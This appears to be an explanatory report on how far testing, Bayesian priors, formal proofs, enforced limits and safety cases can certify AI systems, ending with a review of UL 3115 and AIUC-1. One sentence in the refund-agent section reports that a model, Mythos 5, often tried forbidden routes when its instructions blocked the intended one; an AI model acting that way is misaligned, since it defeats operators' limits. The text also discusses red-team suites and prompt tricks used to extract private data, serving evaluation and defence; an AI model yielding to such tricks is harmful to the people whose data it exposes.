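Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 separate faults, each of which makes it fail on one question in 100,000. Its failure rate is 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures a day. Customers complain about 300 of the faults. Engineers repair all 300 properly and store ten test cases for each. The new version passes all 3,000 tests. The rule of three would put the upper bound at 1,000 failures a day, but the 700 faults that nobody reported still cause 7,000. A random sample of 3,000 questions would have contained about 21 failures.

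The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ gives the chance of a clean record when the cases are random. If a developer keeps repairing the system until it passes the suite, a clean record is practically certain whatever the failure rate, so it provides almost no evidence about that rate. It does show that the developer has repaired 300 known faults, which is useful. But if the repairs covered only the wordings stored in the suite, customers would still encounter nearly 10,000 failures a day.

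Passing test cases drawn from past failures doesn't show that a system will do even better in normal use, though a developer might argue that it does because those cases are harder than ordinary questions. The questions don't fall on a single scale of difficulty the way electrical tests fall on a scale of voltage. A question about bereavement fares is in the test because the chatbot once got it wrong, not because it is a harder version of a question about lost bags.

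Public collections of test prompts have a similar problem. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. Without an assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on the failure rate for another, since all the failures could be on inputs the tests didn't cover. Kaur points out that the real messages came from ordinary users. The test prompts could still be close to what attackers type, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

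To use the rule of three, a certifier needs a fresh random sample of real questions that the developer hasn't seen. Even then, the bound applies only to the average failure rate across all questions. If one question in 1,000 is about a medical emergency, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three emergencies. Three correct answers are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent on emergencies. The certifier would do better to test 3,000 emergency questions separately and report both bounds.

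### What red-team suites can certify

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave, often with a fixed set of harmful requests that it should refuse. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, examined eight suites used to support safety claims. Their sizes range from 250 relevant prompts in XSTest to 2,100 in part of SafetyBench. AdvBench has 520 prompts, HarmBench 400 and StrongREJECT 313.

Kaur calculated the probability that a model with a given rate of harmful output would pass with no harmful answers, and called this false certification:

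| True rate of harmful output | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 would therefore get a clean result on an AdvBench-sized suite more often than not. To reduce the chance of false certification to 5 per cent, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1 in 100, and 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995.

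The share of certified models that are unsafe depends on how many unsafe models apply, as well as on these percentages. Suppose 100 models apply, of which 90 fail once in 10,000 prompts and ten fail once in 1,000. With a 520-prompt test, about 85 of the better models and six of the worse ones would pass. With 3,000 prompts, fewer than one of the worse models would pass on average, but about 23 of the better ones would fail.

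Kaur still sees some value in such suites. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 100, because it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. For rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a failure rate of 1 in 100.

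A better method of attack can provide more evidence than a larger suite. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an expert campaign that would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. For a model that might fail on one prompt in 1,000, one such campaign that found nothing would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a suite. In practice, a tester would have to measure the 90 per cent figure by running the campaign on a model known to have the problem, and Kaur found that developers almost never report this. A hundred messages in one campaign also count as a single trial, because the expert chooses each message based on the earlier replies.

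The calculations treat prompts as independent, which they usually aren't, and use assumed rates of harm because few developers publish the true ones. The eight suites also don't all measure the same thing. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The arithmetic is old, as Kaur says. Regardless of these details, suites of this size are adequate for rates around 1 in 100 and far too small for 1 in 10,000.

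### How developers publish a zero

A reader can work out the bound only if the developer publishes the number of tests, and many don't. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked at eight developers and selected one reassuring claim from each, where there was one, in documents published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three gave a count:

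- **OpenAI** reported that o3-mini succeeded in none of 10 runs of one task based on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.
- **Anthropic** reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts at each.
- **Google DeepMind** reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges, with between 5 and 30 attempts at each.

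The three zeros can't be compared directly, because OpenAI counted runs of one task and the others counted tasks. Ten runs without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent on that task. Thirty failed attempts at one of Anthropic's challenges are consistent with a rate of up to about 10 per cent per attempt, if the attempts were independent. Four challenges are also too few to predict much about performance on a fifth.

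Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft made their claims without giving the number of tests. Microsoft, for example, reported a self-harm defect rate of 0 per cent for its Phi-4-Mini model. That could mean no failures in 50 tests or none in 50,000. The rate may not even have been exactly zero, since four failures in 1,000 would also round to 0 per cent. For the eighth developer, Mistral, Singh found no suitable document among 50 news posts.

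Kaur's review of nine developers' documents produced a similar result. Only one measurement in them gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and tests, and none gave the information needed to correct for related cases. Neither review shows how common the problem is across the industry, since both are small and Singh picked single claims. The seven claims Singh selected all date from 2025, and newer documents may be better. Still, the developers presumably had these numbers when they wrote the documents, so publishing them would have taken very little effort.

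### Rates too low to test

For failures that could kill people, even 1 in 1,000 is far too high. Aviation regulators generally want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free flight hours, or about 340,000 years.

According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), two 1993 papers on software argued that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence in them. One was by Littlewood and Strigini, who called such requirements "ultra-high reliability", and the other was by Butler and Finelli.

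The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. Showing that it was 100 times safer would take 27.5 billion miles. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million by 2020. A big enough fleet can eventually cover 275 million miles, but the developer will have changed the software many times by then.

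Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 trials, but a large company could probably afford three billion short prompts. But it would struggle to find that many realistic ones. At a million questions a day, the chatbot's customers would need more than eight years to ask three billion. And if the judge wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000, people would have three million flagged replies to read.

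### Adding what was known before the test

The 1993 argument covers only testing. An engineer who has inspected a simple, well-made safety device has some confidence in it before the first test. The rule of three leaves out that confidence, but Bayesian statistics can include it. Before testing, the assessor estimates how probable various failure rates are. These estimates are called a prior, and the assessor then updates them with the test results.

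A convenient prior can contain unjustified optimism, and when a test finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian methods address this by requiring much less from the assessor, perhaps only the statement that "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate meets our engineering goal." They then derive the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that statement and the test results.

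With no failures, the most pessimistic case is easy to describe. If the system meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it doesn't, its failure rate is just above the bound that the assessor wants to claim, because a system that is only slightly too unreliable is the hardest to catch. After *n* clean tests, the odds in favour of the system are:

final odds = prior odds × ((1 − goal) ÷ (1 − bound))ⁿ

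If the chatbot's goal is 1 failure in 100,000 questions and the claimed bound is 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in the goal needs about 755 clean tests to reach 95 per cent confidence. This raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 2,970 tests, almost the same as under the rule of three, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs about 5,190.

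*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how prior confidence in a self-driving car's safety changes the number of test miles required. The goal is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the car meets that goal, 69 million fatality-free miles would support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it would take 476 million miles.

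Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing by three-quarters, but the reduction is only as justified as that evidence. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs the tests only to raise it to 95. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure partly on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to have dangerous faults. They expect the best support for a high figure to come from simple safety devices that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. A program that blocks every refund above $100 might also justify 90 per cent confidence, since engineers can verify it without relying on sampling. It is hard to see what would justify 90 per cent for a language model's answers about health.

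The method assumes that a good system only just meets its goal, so no number of clean tests can support a bound on the failure rate lower than that goal. Salako and Zhao found that a growing clean record can eventually reduce confidence in the system if the assessor starts with too little confidence and suspects that the tests are correlated. This can happen because a very long clean run may mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy situation.

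When a test reveals a fault and it is repaired, keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than discarding the record and starting the count again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work showing this.

One example is a safety system that must have a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands. Under a common textbook prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, it must first handle 4,602 test demands without a failure. One failure roughly doubles the total, to 9,229. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst case consistent with them, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure, or between 52,000 and 63,000 with one. With some starting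 beliefs, no number of clean tests can restore confidence after a failure. This happens, for example, when the assessor has said only that the software might be free of faults, and nothing about how bad it could be otherwise.

### Borrowing the previous version's record

A new version of a chatbot has no record of its own, but its predecessor may have answered millions of questions. Littlewood and colleagues worked out in 2020 how to use a predecessor's record when there is evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. The same approach covers an unchanged system that moves to a new environment.

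Suppose the old chatbot answered 10 million questions without a serious failure, so that its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10 million. For simplicity, assume this limit is certain. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, and wants to claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence. By the formula above, the assessor needs about 77,000 clean tests of the new version, compared with about 300,000 without the old record.

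The result then depends on the 90 per cent confidence that the update did not increase the rate of serious failures. A higher average benchmark score isn't enough to justify that figure, because Sheng and Lu found that updates that raised average accuracy still made some previously correct answers wrong. An assessor could instead count how many of the developer's past updates increased the rate of serious failures. Ninety per cent is reasonable if two of the last 40 did, but not if ten did. Small edits to the instructions and switches to a different model should be counted separately.

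The operating profile must also stay roughly the same. A record of ten million questions about claims is little help if the new version will also advise people on symptoms. Somebody must also have been looking for failures, because an absence of complaints is weak evidence that there were none. The supplier could have people check a random sample of the old answers, but then only the sampled answers count toward the record.

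*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) adds that the records need enough detail. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a hazard. If the log says only that the monitor failed, the assessor has to guess which kind of failure it was. The paper finds that a seemingly cautious way of guessing can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chatbot's log that records only "bad answer" has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish an unhelpful reply about parking from a wrong one about chest pain.

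The supplier can also build up a record for the new version gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, in which a developer starts with a limited release and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. If the supplier sent 1 per cent of its traffic to the new chatbot, it would collect 10,000 real questions a day. Three days without a serious failure would bring the upper bound to 1 in 10,000, if someone checked all 30,000 answers. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, about three customers would receive a seriously wrong answer in those three days, compared with about 300 in a full release.

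## What evidence can cover inputs that no test contains?

A clean random sample lets a certifier bound the average failure rate, but not predict how the insurer's chatbot will answer a particular question outside the sample. Some other kinds of evidence can cover untested inputs. A tester can sometimes prove that an answer stays the same for every input close to a tested one. A certifier can define a large family of prompts and certify a failure rate for the whole family. An engineer can add a simple program that blocks certain actions whatever the input. A developer can combine this evidence with test results in one argument, called a safety case.

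### Guarantees around a single input

An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the image so slightly that a person sees no difference. There are far too many slight alterations to test one by one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to cover them all at once by having the classifier vote on noisy copies of the image. For a photograph of a stop sign, the method works like this:

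1. The tester chooses a noise level, σ, and makes 100 copies of the photograph, adding a different random amount to every pixel.
2. The classifier labels the copies. The most common label, here "stop sign", becomes the candidate answer.
3. The tester makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many the classifier labels "stop sign". From the count, the tester calculates *p*, a lower bound on the true share at 99.9 per cent confidence.
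4. If *p* is above one-half, the tester certifies that "stop sign" will win the vote for every image within a distance *R* of the original. Otherwise, the tester certifies nothing.

The certified distance, or radius, is:

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It converts 97.7 per cent into 2, so if *p* is 97.7 per cent and σ is 0.5, *R* is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by a distance of 1, and so does changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each.

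The method works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues proved that at a distance *d* from the original, the share of votes for "stop sign" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In this example, that lower bound is 84 per cent at a distance of 0.5 and falls to 50 per cent at a distance of 1, where another label could win.

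The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for a network of any size. But noise makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best version for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 per cent of photographs correctly, but only 49 per cent were both labelled correctly and certified to that radius. For the best version at a radius of 3, those figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Later methods have probably improved on these results, but even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can't prove that *p* is exactly 1, just as a clean test record can't prove a failure rate of zero, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ with that many copies.

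The guarantee covers only the version of the classifier that takes a vote, so the maker would have to sell that version. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, whether or not the answer is correct. Stickers on a stop sign would usually change the image by much more than the radius. For example, a sticker that turned 1,000 pixels from black to white would move the image by a distance of more than 30.

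No agreed measure of closeness exists for text. "Can I claim the bereavement fare after I travel?" and "Can I claim the bereavement fare before I travel?" differ by one word, but under Air Canada's policy they had opposite answers. "My gran died and I've already flown, can I get some money back?" shares few words with the first question but means nearly the same thing. A tester can change a pixel's brightness by a small amount, but there is no similar small step from "after" to "before". Language models convert sentences into lists of numbers, and a tester can measure the distance between those lists, but a short distance doesn't guarantee that two sentences mean the same thing.

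### Proofs about whole networks

In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries either to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. For example, if a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, and *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. A verifier can compute ranges like this for each layer of the network in turn. If the final range is too wide to show whether the network behaves correctly, the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again. The best tools use a refined version of this method.

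*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such tools. One set of 186 problems concerned 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Three tools settled every problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. When researchers first studied these networks, some of the calculations took days and others never finished.

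The collision networks have only five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The competition also included image classifiers with millions of parameters, and one with 138 million, but for these the region usually covers only tiny changes in brightness to one picture. Even then, a verifier can run out of time. The tool that later won the competition tried 60,000 problems on six classifiers trained to be easier to verify, and left 5 per cent unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. One of these classifiers labelled 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66 per cent that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255.

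Most language models are transformers, a type of network that is particularly hard to verify. For one set of verification problems, researchers shrank two image transformers to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions of parameters.

The competition included some text. Researchers took sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and generated variants with typos, changed words or new phrasing. They converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, drew the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence, and used the verifiers to check whether a small classifier gave every point in the box the same label. Such a proof covers more than the variants the researchers generated. But the box may leave out a rewording that nobody generated, or include a sentence with a different meaning. The proof also starts from the 30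 numbers, so it doesn't cover the much larger model that produced them.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished new tool gave 955. Proofs also often assume exact arithmetic, but the chips that run the network round numbers, which can matter when an input is very close to the boundary between two answers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

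### Certifying a rate over a family of prompts

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that proofs about a network's internals don't scale to modern language models, and that some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs. They certify a pass rate instead. The certifier writes a probabilistic specification made up of a distribution of prompts, a rule for judging the answers and a required pass rate. The certifier then draws random prompts from the distribution and calculates bounds on the model's actual pass rate.

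For the insurer's chatbot, a short program could combine one of 50 drinks, one of 200 health conditions and one of 20 ways of asking whether the drink helps, which makes 200,000 possible questions. If the chatbot answers 3,000 random ones without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, or about 200 bad answers among the 200,000. The certificate would cover about 197,000 untested questions, but only by bounding the overall failure rate. It would not cover questions about herbal tea unless the list of drinks included it.

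Lumos is a programming language for writing such specifications. The user first draws a graph whose points are pieces of a scenario and whose lines show which pieces belong together. The program picks connected pieces at random, fills in a template and sends the resulting prompt to the model. For one test, the pieces included a car, a road barrier, an empty road and the weather. A driving simulator turned each combination into a picture, and the program sent it with a question to a model that accepts images. The pieces the program had chosen determined the right answer in advance.

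Chaudhary and colleagues tested two fairly small, older models with 200 pictures for each combination of question and weather. These are the 95 per cent bounds on how often the models answered correctly:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the car stop here? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
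| Must the car stop here? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The paper calls Qwen2-VL's failure in the rain a critical safety risk. That seems too strong, because a right turn was always possible in these pictures, so a wrong answer meant refusing to turn. In the paper's example, the model refused because of poor visibility, as a cautious driver might. Llava made a more dangerous mistake when it described the road as clear with a barrier straight ahead. Both errors lower a pass rate equally, so a certificate should also state which kind of failure it counts.

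The certified rate depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Qwen2-VL answered the question about turning correctly in 83.2 per cent of the clear pictures and 6 per cent of the rainy ones. If it rains for a tenth of the driving time, the overall rate is 0.9 × 83.2 + 0.1 × 6, or about 75 per cent. If it rains half the time, the rate is about 45 per cent. Neither figure applies to snow, because the specification did not include it.

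Certifiers can make the distribution of test cases more realistic by modelling the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) does this for automatic trains. The engineer lists the kinds of weather, track, signals and people that a train may meet, estimates how often each occurs, and describes how they depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations and draws test cases to match. This should work better for trains than for chatbots, since engineers have many years of weather records but can't know what users will ask next year. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures rather than picking prompts at random, so even a very low certified failure rate gives little protection against them.

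The certified rate also depends on how the model chooses its replies. Chaudhary and colleagues used random mixtures of known tricks to try to extract an email address from Qwen3, a small language model. With one ordinary reply to each prompt, the certified rate of keeping the address private was 94 to 99 per cent. When they used a tool that bounds the probability across all possible replies, including those that the model's normal settings make rare, the average bounds fell to 52 to 76 per cent. A certificate for the first rate would therefore need to specify the settings.

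### Proving part of the input space and sampling the rest

Testing for rare failures requires very large samples. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, reduce the sample by proving what they can and testing only the remainder. Their tool divides a program's inputs into regions and tries to prove, for each region, that every input leads to the same outcome. If it can't, it runs the program on random inputs from that region. The margin of error is the sampling error plus the share of use that falls in regions the tool has neither proved nor sampled.

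One example is a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57 per cent of use. A single proof covers the other 99.43 per cent. The tool then samples only from the remaining region, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input.

If a proof covers all but a thousandth of use, showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three million clean runs within that thousandth, instead of the three billion needed without the proof. In practice, proof doesn't always help. On 126 public test programs, the tool found the exact rate for 59, but it gave a tighter result than plain sampling on only 64.

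The tool handles ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, not neural networks, and Ray and Thakkar assume the distribution of inputs is known exactly. Still, most AI systems contain some ordinary code. Suppose the insurer's chatbot answers 90 per cent of questions from a fixed set of replies, and engineers have checked the replies and the code that selects them. The certifier could then support a bound of 1 in 1,000 with 300 clean tests on the other 10 per cent of questions, instead of 3,000 on all questions.

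### Limits that a separate program enforces

Engineers often put simple safeguards around complicated machines. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the order of steps in a European machinery standard. Designers first remove or reduce a hazard, for instance by fitting a weaker motor. Next they add protection, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone reaches in. They rely on warnings only for the remaining risks.

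Simple safeguards are attractive partly because they can be much more reliable than a neural network. At the strictest level of a common safety standard, a protective function may fail at most about once in 10,000 uses. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical machine-learning classifiers at between one in ten and one in 1,000. Newer models may do better, but a certifier would still find it easier to vouch for the light barrier.

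The same idea can set operating limits for an AI system. Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle refunds but doesn't let it pay anyone. The agent can only send a booking number and an amount to a separate payment program, which pays if three conditions hold:

- The customer has logged in to the account that made the booking.
- Refunds on that booking, including this one, come to no more than $100 or the fare paid, whichever is lower.
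- The day's automatic refunds, including this one, come to no more than $5,000.

Suppose an airline's AI agent can request refunds, but a separate payment program automatically pays only those of $100 or less, up to a total of $5,000 a day, and sends any other request to an employee. Even if a customer tricked the agent into approving everything, the airline would lose no more than $5,000 a day in automatic refunds. The certifier can establish this without testing any prompts, because the payment program doesn't take the conversation as input. Engineers can inspect all of the program's code and test edge cases, such as a request for $100.01, a negative amount, or two requests that arrive together and might both pass before the program has recorded either. The certificate would cover the payment program and the actions it permits, so the airline could replace the language model without losing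 the guarantee.

The certifier must also check that the agent has no other way to give money away, such as issuing travel vouchers or changing the fare record that the payment program reads. Telling the agent not to use these routes is not enough, because Mythos 5 often tried a forbidden route when its instructions blocked the intended one. The airline would have to remove the agent's access to them.

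Simple limits make a system less useful. Adler and Klaes point out that a robot that stops whenever something is in its way gets less done than one that steers around people. But to steer safely, the robot must recognise people and predict their movements, which usually takes machine learning and brings back the original problem. At the airline, a customer with a genuine $400 claim would have to wait for an employee. A checker that could judge whether the claim sounded genuine would probably need its own language model.

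Many harms don't involve an amount that a program can compare with a limit. Air Canada's chatbot made a false promise but paid out no money, so a cap on refunds would not have stopped it. The payment program also couldn't stop the agent from recommending red wine for a health problem, revealing another customer's details, or telling people that they have no claim when they do. Nor would it prevent unfair treatment. If the agent turned down valid claims more often when customers wrote in poor English, each refusal would still be within the limits. The airline could restrict the agent to a list of approved sentences, which a certifier could read in full, but the agent would then be little more useful to customers than a page of frequently asked questions.

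### Combining the evidence in a safety case

The refund agent therefore needs one kind of evidence for its payments and another for its answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safety case combines them. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its writer divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Aviation, rail and nuclear power already use safety cases.

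For the refund agent, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refunds cannot exceed $5,000 a day | Inspection of the payment program and of the agent's permissions | The agent has no other way to pay |
| At most 1 in 1,000 conversations contains false information about fares | 3,000 fresh, random conversations without a failure | The judge catches false answers, and customers keep asking similar questions |
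| Known faults have not returned | A clean run of the regression suite on this version | The stored cases match current policy, and repeated runs have made luck unlikely |
| Staff will find and correct new faults quickly | Weekly checks of random conversations, and records of complaints and repairs | Reviewers notice errors that customers miss |

The regression suite belongs in the third row. It can't support the claim in the second row, because the developer has already repaired the system to pass the suite. Field monitoring, in the fourth row, can show that an earlier claim was wrong. For example, if reviewers found five false promises in the next 1,000 random conversations, the airline would have to withdraw the claim in the second row.

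Writing down the assumptions lets one company build on another's safety case. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. Its supplier can promise detection only if body heat shows through the workers' clothing. The machine's maker can't guarantee that, so the assumption becomes a restriction on what people may wear. Similarly, a model's developer might promise a low rate of harmful answers as long as customers leave a certain filter on. The airline's own safety case would then need evidence that the filter is on.

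AI makes safety cases harder to write. Aircraft engineers specify what each part should do, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues note that there is often no correct answer to compare the system's output with. The developer may argue instead that the system is no worse than the people it replaces, but nobody certified those people. An outside supplier may also update the model without notice.

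Software can at least keep the evidence matched to the right version. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that attaches each test result to a digital fingerprint of the model and a record of the test conditions. The prototype blocks a release unless the required results exist and are good enough. A regression result for last month's model would then not count as evidence for this month's.

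But such a check can't show that the evidence supports the claim. In one of Zhao's examples, the claim that a system is truthful depends on its data being accurate and its search finding the right documents often enough. Both conditions could hold for a chatbot that links to the right page but misstates its contents, as Air Canada's did.

Critics of safety cases worry about this kind of gap, because readers can miss one weak step in a long and persuasive argument. If a case has ten steps that must all hold, and each is independently 95 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument is only about 60 per cent likely to be right. Good evidence for nine of the steps won't help if the tenth is wrong. The author is usually the developer, who wants approval and may not look very hard for the weak step.

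This happened with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must already be safe.

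A certifier can reduce the risk by asking reviewers to find the step most likely to be wrong, rather than to confirm that every claim has some evidence. It could also test the reviewers, for example by giving them a safety case in which someone has deliberately used a regression result to support a claim about the failure rate, and counting how many notice.

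## What do current AI certificates test, and when do they lapse?

Companies can now choose among several AI certificates, which rest on very different evidence. UL Solutions reviews documents about a product. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires hundreds or thousands of tests of an agent's behavior. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures, not a particular product. These certificates nominally last one to three years, but many AI systems change every few weeks, and the schemes treat those changes very differently.

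### UL 3115, a review of documents

UL Solutions published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 and launched a certification service for it three days later. UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria the company writes itself when a new technology has no established UL standard. Robert Slone, the chief scientist, told UL Solutions' news page that the company can update an outline quickly, whereas a single rule for toasters could take nearly five years to introduce. Outlines are faster partly because they skip the review that a full UL standard normally gets from a committee that includes manufacturers and regulators.

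In its launch announcement, UL Solutions (2025) listed robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias as within the scope of UL 3115. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, the outline applies to many kinds of product, alongside the safety standards they already have to meet. A toaster that used a camera and a neural network to judge browning would still have to pass the cheesecloth test, and UL 3115 would cover only the AI.

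UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), dated 20 February, list the evidence that the company may ask for: design documents, descriptions of the development process, code review and demonstrations of the product's performance. Slone described the service as document review only, but in the same interview he said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", and the launch announcement also promised testing. Perhaps he meant that UL's engineers read the results of tests that the developer ran. If so, an engineer certifying the insurer's chatbot would read how the insurer had tested the question about soft drinks and health, but would not ask the chatbot anything.

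Reading documents and code can still be useful, as with the airline's payment program. For the chatbot's answers, though, the review can be no better than the developer's own tests. A buyer would want to know who wrote those tests, how many there were and whether the questions came from real customers.

Under the terms, a certificate for a piece of software does not extend to another product that incorporates it, so a developer's certificate for its model would not cover a chatbot that the insurer built on that model. A certificate for AI safety doesn't certify any other kind of safety. UL's Marketing Claim Verification is a separate service that checks particular advertising claims about data privacy, model transparency or the reproducibility of an algorithm, so a company could truthfully advertise that UL had verified its privacy claim even if nobody at UL had assessed whether the product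 was safe.

If the product meets the requirements, UL issues an assessment report and a certificate that lasts three years. It grants the right to use the UL mark separately, in writing. UL schedules surveillance once a year and charges for it separately. The terms allow unannounced inspections, as they do for toasters. But the stated purpose of the yearly check is to confirm that the company has adequate processes for continuing to meet the requirements, which is less direct than looking inside a toaster taken off the production line.

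### What UL's certificate does not promise

Slone said certification "does not imply the technology is risk-free or permanently approved". UL's service terms are stricter, and prohibit customers from implying in advertising that UL guarantees any aspect of the product, or even that UL is "endorsing or certifying the Product". That is an odd rule for a certification service, and elsewhere the same terms refer to "certification by UL". The lawyers probably wanted customers to write that a product meets UL's requirements without suggesting that UL vouches for it, a difference few people who see the mark will notice.

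UL also limits its liability to the fees and expenses the customer paid for the service. Suppose a developer paid $50,000 for certification and later had to pay $2 million to people its chatbot had given dangerous advice. Under the contract, the developer could recover at most $50,000 from UL, even if UL's engineers had missed an obvious fault. The developer remains responsible for designing and testing the product, and the terms describe UL's work as a supplement to the developer's own.

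After certification, the company must tell UL promptly if it learns that the product could create a substantial hazard, or if it reports a possible hazard to a government agency. It must also keep a record of every complaint it knows of and show UL the record on request. UL could therefore learn of serious failures fairly quickly, if somebody notices them. The terms don't require the company to check a random sample of conversations for errors that customers miss.

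### AIUC-1 and its simulated attacks

AIUC-1 certification is much closer to the way a toaster is tested, because testers send inputs to the system and judge what it does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for certified agents, launched the standard in 2025. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Companies meet them through 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory and the rest depend on what the agent does. A voice agent, for example, is tested for risks specific to voices.

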